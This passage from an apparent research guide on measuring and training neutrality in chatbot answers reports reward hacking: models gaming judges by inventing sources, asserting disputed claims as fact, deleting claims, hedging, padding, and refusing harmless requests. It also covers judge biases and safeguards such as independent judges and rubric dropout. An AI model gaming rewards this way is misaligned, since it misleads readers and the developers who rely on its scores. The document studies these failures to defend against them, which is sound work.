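| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 74.3 | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.9% | 73.7 | 4.2 right for each left |

The last column leaves out failures with no clear lean. Claude had the best sources but made false claims in 41% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 had the fewest false claims but ranked third on neutrality and sources. A single quality score would have hidden these differences. However, the "failed neutrality" label doesn't distinguish accepting a false premise from writing a one-sided summary, so a developer who wanted to reduce Grok's 29.9% failure rate would have to label those answers again in more detail.

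These neutrality rates don't correct for the judge's errors. The judge's sensitivity and specificity averaged 0.85 on the test set. If each was 0.85, the corrected failure rates would be about 3% for Gemini, 4% for Claude, 15% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for Grok. The order would stay the same, but the first two models would look much better. These figures are rough because they assume equal sensitivity and specificity and rest on a test set of only about 160 answers.

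For factual claims, the correction doesn't work. The reported scores imply a specificity of about 0.73, so the judge should have flagged around 27% of true claims. Yet in the main results it flagged fewer than 5% of any model's claims. Wilde and colleagues chose the test claims so that 20% were false, but changing that share wouldn't by itself change the specificity. Either the true claims in the test set must have been unusually difficult, or some of the labels were wrong.

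There is some evidence for both. The experts often disagreed about these claims (alpha 0.39), mostly over how strictly to read words like "most". A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged and the experts had called true, and found 60% of them false or debatable. Developers who want to use the correction should therefore measure the judge's errors on a random sample of the output they plan to evaluate.

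### Checking whether one violation is gone

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model can repair a known defect. Sun and colleagues built such a test from 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors discussed between 2020 and 2024 on the noticeboard for neutrality disputes. Each sentence comes with an editor's description of the violation. The model rewrites the sentence, and the judge passes the rewrite only if it removes that violation completely, keeps the essential facts, and creates no equally serious new problem. The violation fix rate is the share of rewrites that pass.

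A rewrite automatically fails if more than 98% of its characters match the original. This keeps a lenient judge from rewarding a model for copying the sentence. The rule can also reject good edits, since changing "claimed" to "said" in a 200-character sentence leaves about 99% of the characters unchanged.

Sun and colleagues used the test to evaluate Task-Aligned Retrieval, their method for choosing which parts of a policy to show a model. A language model first turns the NPOV policy into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. For each sentence, a model checks every condition separately, and the rewriting model sees only the actions whose conditions are met. The more usual method retrieves the policy passages closest in meaning to the sentence. For a sentence about a militant group, that method may return advice on describing political movements instead of the relevant rule on attributing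 disputed descriptions.

| Guidance | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Most similar passages (best setting) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Without guidance, Qwen scored almost perfectly for preserving facts and fluency, which suggests that it mostly copied the sentences. Supplying the policy clearly helped both models. It is less certain that supplying only the rules that apply works better than supplying all of them, because the difference was about five sentences for DeepSeek and two for Qwen.

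Every sentence in the test contains a violation before the model edits it, so the fix rate measures only how often the model repairs violations. A model could repair nearly all of them and still write many new ones in its own articles.

### From a profile to a repair

Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, turn a profile into instructions automatically. Their tasks were competition mathematics, question answering and logic, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise, so the results don't show that the method would improve style. It has four steps:

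1. The model attempts a set of problems five times, and the program keeps the reasoning behind every wrong answer.
2. A stronger model finds the earliest mistake in each attempt and sorts the mistakes into categories, reusing existing categories where it can.
3. The program drops categories that occurred in only one problem and keeps the ten with the most failures.
4. The stronger model writes advice for each category, with a wrong and a right example, and the program adds this to the original prompt.

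With GPT-4.1-mini, the method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.1% to 69.1%, compared with 67.7% for the best rival. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it raised accuracy from 74.2% to 77.5%, just above a rival's 77.2%. It developed the prompt using about a third as many tokens as the more token-efficient of its two rivals.

To test what the taxonomy contributed, Singh and colleagues left it out and wrote the advice from ten raw failures. Average accuracy on two of the benchmarks fell by 1.4 points, out of a total gain of about 4.2. Shortening the advice to a sentence or two per category lowered it by 2.2 points. This suggests that, for a style policy, a full codebook entry might work better in a prompt than the name of a defect alone.

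The researchers also counted the errors again with the new prompt, and all but one of the most common categories had become rarer. But they used the same problems the advice came from, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on new problems.

The method would need changes to work for style. A style policy has no answer key, so people or a tested judge would have to find the failures, and one text can contain several defects rather than one earliest mistake. Choosing categories by frequency alone could also leave out a rare but serious defect, such as an invented source.

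A developer reading the invented profile above would probably start with vague attribution, which rose from 25 answers to 45. Reading those answers should show whether the model had named sources available. If it did, advice with paired examples might be enough, such as a pair in which "critics say" is replaced with the name of the critic in the source. If it had no sources, the same advice could lead it to invent names, so the developer would need to give it access to search or train it to leave the claim out. An instruction may also have little effect on a strong habit, such as the clichés in the LAMP paragraphs. After any repair, the next profile should use new prompts and include every category, especially unsupported attribution.

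## How can a model satisfy the labels without following the policy?

Suppose a chatbot writes "Critics say the reform failed" in an answer about a school reform. An annotator labels "Critics say" as vague attribution, and the developer trains the model to avoid that label. The chatbot's sources include a 2024 audit in which an economist, Mara Venn, concluded that the reform had not raised exam results. Other researchers dispute this. The model can remove the vague attribution in at least four ways:

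| What the model does | New text | Does it follow the policy? | Label that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim | "The reform failed." | No. It presents a disputed opinion as fact. | Editorialising |
| Invents a critic | "The education researcher Daniel Orme says the reform failed." | No. Orme doesn't exist. | Unsupported attribution, if the annotator looks for Orme in the sources |
| Deletes the claim | (Nothing) | No. Readers no longer learn that anyone doubts the reform. | Missing viewpoint, which applies to the whole text |
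| Names a real source | "The economist Mara Venn concluded in a 2024 audit that the reform had not raised exam results." | Yes. | None |

Naming Venn works only because the new sentence also reports what she found. "Mara Venn says the reform failed" would name a real person but might attribute to her more than she wrote.

The verdicts in the table hold only because the claim is disputed and has an identifiable source.

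A reward that counts only vague attributions gives all four rewrites the same score. Adding a label for editorialising removes the incentive to assert the claim. A label for unsupported attribution removes the incentive to invent a critic, but only if someone checks that the critic exists. Deletion is the hardest to discourage because it leaves no text to label.

### How the error count can fall without better text

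Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training earns a higher reward without improving in the way the developer intended. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earned more reward. Wikipedia's volunteers similarly warn editors that removing the signs of AI writing doesn't remove the underlying problems.

Asserting the claim and inventing a critic both move the defect into another category, so a developer who measures only vague attribution will think the training worked. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar shift when a penalty for length made a model's answers overconfident. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for correct answers and for desirable behaviours. By step 1,302 of training, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. According to the paper, changing the reward weights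 "just relocates the hack", because the model can still earn the behaviour points with a wrong answer.

Hedging can spread because it helps a text avoid several labels at once. "The reform may arguably have fallen short of some expectations" cites nobody and asserts very little, so an annotator may find nothing to mark, even though it tells readers less than the original did. Political Consistency Training describes two shortcuts that also raise a score without making a model neutral: being equally cautious about everything and adopting whatever view the prompt suggests.

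If a judge mainly recognises familiar phrases, the model can switch to other phrases with the same fault. "The reform has attracted criticism" is as vague as "Critics say", but a judge that looks for unnamed experts and critics may pass it.

A model can also satisfy the labels by writing less, since counting defects per text favours short answers, and refusals even more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that models handling images and text learned to exploit lopsided rewards by refusing too many harmless or ambiguous requests.

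### Judges that prefer vague and padded answers

A judge's preferences partly determine which of these habits a model picks up. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five features that judges might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. To create pairs of answers that differed in one feature and as little else as possible, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down again. The study compared these two versions. Because both were rewrites, any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out.

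Vagueness in this study means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. One example is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." This differs from vague attribution, but both give readers little they can check.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three model judges, all now old. The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4%. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. On average across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for a strong reward model (+0.36).

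The training data may explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs used to train the reward models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model can apparently turn a mild tendency in its data into a strong preference.

To repair the reward models, the researchers added contrasting examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the model to keep scoring the other answer higher. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the models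 had not favored those two features more than people did before this training. Average disagreement across all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

Developers who try this should therefore first measure which features their judge overvalues and add contrasting examples only for those. The researchers tested the repaired models only as judges, so it is unclear how much training a chatbot with one would reduce the chatbot's vagueness.

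### Reward hacking with rubrics

Several studies from 2026 examine reward hacking with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to one prompt, such as "mentions the usual dose". A model judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. Like an error taxonomy, a rubric replaces one overall judgement with many small ones.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of three frontier models checked the judges' decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

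With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions:

- In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge treated something the answer had left unstated as if it were there.
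- In 29%, the judge accepted something related to the criterion but not the same.

A codebook can reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound tests. "Names the source and reports its claim accurately" should be two checks, since a sentence like "Mara Venn says the reform failed" can name the source but misreport her claim.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare the medical model before and after training with that judge. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

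The researchers think the rubrics were lopsided. Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding faults or being correct carried 8.6%. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is only correlational, and the reference judges were models.

A style taxonomy usually has the opposite imbalance, because nearly every label marks something the text should not contain, so training against it is more likely to produce thin, evasive text than crowded text. A developer could counter this by also rewarding content that an answer should include, such as the main opposing view.

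Reward hacking can begin at very different points in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a reward to see when a small model would exploit them. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus for a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

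A planted bias could seriously harm the model's performance. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a planted bonus for self-praise.

Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was already common in good answers. This could be a problem for attribution, because phrases like "according to the economist" mostly appear in text that complies with the policy. A judge that rewards such phrases without checking the source might soon teach a model to invent sources like Daniel Orme.

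### Changes of stance and tone in rewriting

A text can also lose its meaning without any training, when someone asks a model to revise it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) studied this with 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each essay, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay.

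The models changed the essays much more than the students did. In general revisions, they increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%, while the students' changes were typically under 5%. The models also used 57–90% more adjectives. Even when told to make only minimal edits, they used 40–87% more. Loaded adjectives are a common form of editorialising, but these counts don't show how many of the new words would break a style policy.

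Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the comparison, but Claude kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. An annotator who saw only the new version might notice the odd logic but couldn't know that the student had argued the opposite.

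In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without access to write an essay that GPT-4o classified as taking no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. Only 27 people were heavy users, so the percentage is also imprecise.

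If the finding holds, these essays show another way a model can satisfy a neutrality label without following the policy. The participants had to write an argumentative essay, so labels that ignore this would reward the model for removing the argument. When a model revises someone's text, a developer should compare the claims in the two versions as well as label the new one.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

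Developers can test with a different judge, withhold some categories from training, check facts alongside style, keep the test prompts unpublished, and have people read text that the judge passed. Most of the evidence comes from work on medicine, science and other tasks, not on neutrality.

The best-supported check is to score answers with a second judge that isn't used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score answers to questions from outside the training data. In the medical run with the 8B model, both judges' scores rose at first. At about step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In the science run, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Most late answers consisted largely of repeated headings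 and placeholder lists. Claude's scores would have let a developer stop training at the peak, which GPT-4o-mini's scores alone would not have revealed.

A second judge can also confirm that an improvement is real. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two other models to rescore answers from a system trained with a rubric. These judges saw a reference answer but not the rubric, and their scores still showed the gains.

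Changing the judge is not always enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained against one judge can learn to mislead others, and that a judge's agreement with a reference on a fixed test did not predict how well it would work in training. Mahmoud and colleagues' results also suggest that a second judge should sometimes work without the codebook, since their panel reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric.

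There is some support for withholding categories. One way is to exclude a category from training entirely and use it only as a test. A developer might train on vague attribution and editorialising, for example, then check whether unsupported attributions and missing viewpoints have become more common. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) did something similar with AI agents that have to follow rules when they use tools. On a set of tasks and rules excluded from training, the trained agent still broke the rules 16.7% of the time. The paper claims that good behaviour transferred measurably, but not that the agent had learned what policies mean in general. The drawback is that the withheld category can't help improve the model.

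Yang and colleagues tested the other form. Their method ignores a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Late in training, Claude gave the 8B model an average science score of 57.4% when about half the criteria were ignored, compared with 50.4% when the full rubric was used. In medicine, the scores were 30.1% and 28.2%. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none.

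The method worked better when near-duplicate criteria were ignored together, because otherwise the remaining one still rewarded the same shortcut. In a style taxonomy, editorialising and promotional wording might need to be ignored together. Each setting was run only once. The medical model's best score was almost the same with the method as without it (31.5% against 31.2%), so the main benefit is protection against training for too long. Every criterion still affects the reward at some point, so none of them can serve as an independent test.

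A factual check is the obvious way to catch an invented critic. *What Broke & Why* recommends using correctness as a gate, so that a model earns points for behaviour only if its answer is correct. For style, a text would earn credit for good attribution only if the people it names made the claims attributed to them. The decline in factual correctness that Mahmoud and colleagues found shows why such a check is needed, but the case for applying a gate to style rests on analogy. A gate wouldn't discourage a model from deleting claims, because a text with no claims contains no false ones, so it needs to be combined with a check for missing viewpoints.

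Unpublished test prompts keep a developer from measuring only how well the model has learned the test. The evidence that they help is indirect. Political Consistency Training had its largest lead over commercial models on wordings that closely resembled its training prompts. But new prompts are not enough. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the training judge's score kept rising even on questions from outside the training data, and only the stronger judge's score showed the decline.

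There is a good rationale for having people read unflagged text, but little direct evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic judges, concludes that rubric judges mostly err by accepting too much. Yang and colleagues likewise found that their training judge credited many criteria that Claude rejected, but rejected no more than 3.1% of criteria that Claude would have credited. If a style judge is equally lenient, most of its mistakes will be in texts it passed, and a developer who reads only the flagged texts will miss them.

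A style judge is less certain to be lenient. The rubric judges were mostly looking for something good, but a style judge looks for defects, and if it is too ready to find what it looks for, it might report too many. GPT-5 reported too many defects in the slop study when the researchers asked it about one category at a time. People should therefore read samples of both flagged and unflagged text.

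The readers also need the sources, or they can't tell that the model has left out Venn's audit. They could list the main views in the sources before they see the answer, then check which of those views the answer includes.

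## Whose standard do the labels encode, and what do they miss?

Before readers can check whether an answer covers the main views, someone has to decide which views those are. On whether schools should teach creationism, one developer might list only the views found in reliable publications, while another might include any argument that many people find convincing. Both could use the label "missing viewpoint" but would apply it to different answers.

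### How a definition can settle a dispute

Hoffmann and colleagues based SHQ-NPOV, Google's dataset of answers on controversial topics, on Wikipedia's policy. Unlike the policy, they don't rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, so an answer may give a peer-reviewed study and a widely held moral position equal standing. They acknowledge that this is very different from an encyclopedia's aim.

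They made the change to reduce polarisation by helping readers understand people they disagree with. They compare it to reflective listening, in which showing people that you have understood them can make them less defensive and more willing to hear other views. Someone who opposes euthanasia on religious grounds may stop reading an answer that treats faith as an inferior kind of reason. Science also can't settle many of these questions, such as whether assisted death is wrong.

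The objection comes from Wikipedia's own rule against false balance. Giving a study and a moral position equal standing does little harm when they answer different questions, but it can mislead when a spiritual argument depends on a factual claim that research contradicts. For example, an answer on "Teaching creationism in school", one of the dataset's topics, could fairly report that some parents want schools to respect their faith. If it also presented divine creation and evolution as equally good accounts of where species come from, an annotator following Wikipedia would label it false balance, but one following the changed definition might not.

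Hoffmann and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding topics with a scientific consensus and topics that question the dignity or validity of some people. But people also disagree about where those exclusions should apply. The list still includes transgender rights, LGBT adoption rights and "born gay", and some readers would say that debating these topics calls people's dignity into question. The four writers who agreed on what counted as a real controversy had different religions and lived in three countries, but they were all between 20 and 40 and had similar incomes.

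It is also unclear how far the scores reflect the changed definition. The crowdworkers read Wikipedia's definition before they rated the answers. The model that judged the final results was given a one-sentence version, which requires significant views "published by reliable sources" and doesn't mention equal standing. The trained model's 99% neutrality rate therefore doesn't show how often it followed the researchers' own standard. The researchers leave open how neutrality should be defined.

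### Approval from readers on both sides

Wikipedia's editors and Forum AI's expert panels define neutrality through rules, whereas Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define it through the reactions of readers who disagree with each other. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval from each side of an issue. The researchers discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. If the choice weren't limited to the frontier, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

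The test of the definition covered 20 disputed issues in American politics, such as abortion and gun control, with ten questions on each. The questions came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly charged. Five models answered every question in their usual way. For every question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer that gave both sides a short paragraph of equal length. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

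The 7,434 American participants each stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The scores below come from the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 means "strongly disagree" and 1 means "strongly agree":

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
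| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer best met the definition on 12 of the 20 issues. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about an issue can often agree on what makes a good answer. However, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.68 is mild approval and doesn't mean 68% of readers approved. Some issues were also much harder than average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side.

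Participants also explained what they liked or disliked. About 7% of the ratings of the models' usual answers were very low, averaging 0.25 or less across seven statements. A language model classified the comments on these low ratings and identified complaints about one-sidedness in 49%, advocacy in 24% and unsuitable tone in 17%, or roughly 3%, 2% and 1% of all ratings of the usual answers. The true rates are probably higher, because participants who gave middling scores may have had the same complaints.

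Readers' complaints can't simply replace annotators' labels. Balanced answers received very low ratings less often (4%), but 45% of the comments accompanying those ratings still complained of one-sidedness, even though the answers gave both sides equal space. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Some readers objected to the other side appearing at all. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Under a policy that requires opposing views, that complaint isn't evidence of a defect.

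Readers can also approve of text that is false. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect readers to reject misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research. Experiments by Hosking and colleagues give some reason to doubt that readers would do this, because ordinary readers missed most of the factual errors in the texts they checked.

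Another objection is that treating a powerful group and a weak one equally may preserve an injustice. The researchers reply that equal approval gives a minority more weight than its size would. They add that favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to different sources, and that people often dispute which side is weaker.

Counting readers also changes which views get into an answer. The researchers suggest that an answer with room for k positions should represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, so with room for four, a quarter of the public would be enough. This rule would not guarantee a place for a view that nearly all specialists hold but few other people share, whereas Wikipedia's policy would.

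### Can a measured tone do harm?

Editors' rules and readers' approval both tend to favour calm prose. In the balanced approval study, a model classified 88% of the comments from readers who liked a balanced answer as praising a respectful, neutral tone. But a calm text can leave people out or make a weak claim seem sound.

In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025) had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles and write a new article on the same topic as each. Six people rated all the versions from −3 to 3 for racial, gender and political bias, tone, and how factual they seemed. On average, they rated the edited articles 0.3 points more factual than the originals and the new ones 0.4 points less factual. Articles with a more polite tone also tended to seem more truthful.

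Kaeberlein and Alikhani conclude that a measured tone can leave less room for relevant voices and make misinformation more convincing, especially in articles about human rights. On their scale for racial bias, an article could earn a high score by quoting the people affected, while one about immigration that ignored the minorities involved would normally get 0. When GPT-4o wrote its own versions of articles with positive scores, the scores typically fell by about 0.4 points, which the researchers take as a sign that voices had disappeared.

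The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only two of the 20 typical shifts reported for articles initially rated low or high were statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither concerned racial bias or the credibility of edited articles. With so few raters, some ratings would move towards the middle anyway, because an article that gets an unusually low rating by chance will probably get a higher one next time. The ratings also measured how factual an article seemed, so they can't show that false claims in particular became more convincing.

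There is a good case for restraint in reference writing, because an encyclopedia serves readers on every side of a dispute. A chatbot that sounded indignant about one injustice but not another would be taking sides. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes how editors at a Nordic online encyclopedia chose similar restraint for a chatbot that uses the encyclopedia's articles to answer questions.

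The researchers held two workshops, each with four senior editors. Before the second, each editor corrected three answers from a set of 20 that the prototype had given to real users. The group then criticised four answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written in deliberately provocative styles, such as a social media post with emojis. The editors had struggled to turn their ideas about tone into rules, but they reacted strongly to these examples and could then say what was wrong. The process produced five general values and twelve rules.

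The editors asked for answers that begin with a summary, define essential terms, avoid unnecessary jargon and set historical facts in their time and place. They wanted the chatbot to avoid emotional or normative judgements, figurative language, assumptions about the reader and the word "you". One editor warned that a writer who tries to get inside the reader's head is "on rather shaky ground". The project then replaced the conversational format with an impersonal one that puts the summary first.

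Writers can show this kind of restraint without the silence that Kaeberlein and Alikhani worry about. A calm article can quote an angry resident, because attributed judgements don't count as editorialising, and a codebook can treat removing a relevant quotation as a defect.

The rules reflect the priorities of the people who wrote them. The editors were prepared to lose some readers to keep a tone they thought suitable, and one said it was fine for an encyclopedia to expect some effort from its readers. The managers, who own the project and can override the editors' rules, cared more about reaching young and less educated people. No readers took part in the workshops.

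### What labels on visible words can't register

One answer the editors criticised was about a form of neurodivergence. Everything in it was true, but it left out information that readers needed to avoid a prejudiced conclusion. One editor said that such an answer would have to be longer and more complex.

A length limit affects how neutral an answer can be. Hoffmann and colleagues chose answers of one or two paragraphs because readers prefer short ones, accepting that they would be less complete. The 150-word limit in the balanced approval study may also partly explain why 43% of the comments accompanying very low ratings of the models' usual answers complained of oversimplification.

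Most of the faults that span labels miss become visible only when the annotator compares the answer with something else. These invented examples concern a planned dam:

| Fault | Example | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted view | The answer gives the engineers' case but not that of the villagers who would have to move. | A list of the main views in the sources |
| Selected facts | The answer reports how much power the dam would produce but not that its cost has doubled. | A list of the main findings in the sources |
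| Altered quotation | A farmer who supports the dam appears as an opponent. | The farmer's original statement |
| Unequal treatment across answers | The model lists ten objections to one party's dam and two mild concerns about the other party's. | Answers to matched questions about both dams |

Altered quotations may be common. *Fair or Framed?* (2025) reports that language models writing news articles reversed the speaker's position in 33–38% of quotations, despite instructions not to distort them. A sentence that attributes an altered quotation to a named speaker still passes the "Who?" test for vague attribution.

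Labels based on words can also miss a writer's attitude to a subject. Kaeberlein and Alikhani tried an automatic bias detector that uses a language model. It gave the same rating to two articles, one that dismissed sexism, racism, homophobia and transphobia as arbitrary and fictional, and one that explained why they are wrong. The researchers suspect that the detector was mostly responding to certain words.

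Averages can hide the unequal treatment that Political Consistency Training tests for. Grok's approval scores from the two sides differed by only about 0.01 on average, but the liberal side approved more of its answers on abortion and the conservative side more of its answers on deportation. Developers should therefore compare the two sides' scores on each topic before averaging them.

Every text leaves things out, so annotators need a rule for which omissions count as errors. One reasonable rule is to count an omission if the missing item could change what a fair-minded reader concludes, or if the policy specifically requires it. The annotator should also write down what is missing, because "omits the villagers' objection to moving" is much easier for others to dispute than "unbalanced". If two people separately list the views a text should include, the differences between their lists will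 also show where the standard is unclear.

### What written criteria leave out

Even a codebook that covers omissions may miss qualities that nobody has managed to describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts and turned them into 42 tasks, such as predicting which news articles editors would put on a homepage and which short stories Reddit users would vote for.

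For each task, they compared three ways of predicting the preferred text. One used only programs that check a text automatically. Another added written criteria that a language model applied. The last also learned directly from the texts and people's choices, so it could use patterns that nobody had put into words. Each method got a score for how often it ranked a preferred text above another, with 0.5 for guessing. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is then:

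Share captured = (score with written criteria − 0.5) / (score of the full model − 0.5)

For the Reddit stories, the scores were 0.665 and 0.792, so the 144 criteria captured about 57% of the higher score's margin over 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292). With eight criteria, the score was 0.607 and the share about 37%. Searching for more criteria, improving their wording and using stronger judges didn't close the gap.

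Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in journalism, law, coding and mathematics, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. They worked best for selections by experts, such as prizes, and worst for votes by large groups. When two annotators studied texts that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria, they often found clear writing, a surprise or an original idea.

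Criteria could lose even more of their value when the researchers turned them into automatic checks. In humour, programs captured only about a third of what the written criteria captured. In mathematics, checks for correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, scoring at most 0.55. The best written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, scored about 0.65.

Spangher and colleagues also found that the more a preference model emphasised written criteria, the less it captured preferences that the criteria didn't describe. The reverse didn't happen. A developer who trains only on error labels could have the same problem and end up with text that has fewer labelled defects but is less clear or interesting.

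None of the 42 tasks measured neutrality, so these percentages don't measure how much a neutrality codebook misses. Some of the journalism tasks concerned which articles people read most and which drew the most reactions on Twitter, and some of what makes an article popular may be what a style policy is meant to restrain. The researchers don't claim to have proved that the gaps consist of tacit knowledge, meaning shared standards that people can't easily put into words. They tested other explanations, such as poor criteria and weak judges, and found that these didn't account for the gaps. The editors' workshops suggest that people can put some unwritten standards into words once they see a text that breaks them.

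### Labels that people can dispute

Even incomplete labels have an advantage over a single score because people can inspect and dispute them. If an annotator marks an answer about creationism as false balance, a critic can ask which view has too much space and which sources support that judgement. Readers can object to the equal standing of scientific and spiritual arguments in SHQ-NPOV because Hoffmann and colleagues wrote down that decision, which scores alone would not have revealed.

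Overall scores can be partly inspected. Stray and colleagues released participants' ratings and their positions on the issues, so anyone can check which side disliked an answer. But a low rating doesn't show which sentence caused it, and readers' comments don't always show this either.

Labels offer this advantage only if the developer publishes the codebook, including its examples and decisions on doubtful cases. Critics also need a way to change the codebook. Enni and colleagues recognise that their editors had influence but no real power, and suggest that nobody should be able to override the rules without a formal editorial process. They also propose regular sessions in which editors review the chatbot's answers and revise the standard.

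A developer can also measure how much a disputed definition matters by having annotators label the same answers under both versions. Suppose they find false balance in 15% of answers under Wikipedia's rule and in 4% when scientific and spiritual arguments have equal standing. Most of the measured problem then depends on a choice that reasonable people dispute, and the developer should report both figures. If the rates are 15% and 14%, the choice barely changes the total, but the developer should still check whether both versions flag the same answers.
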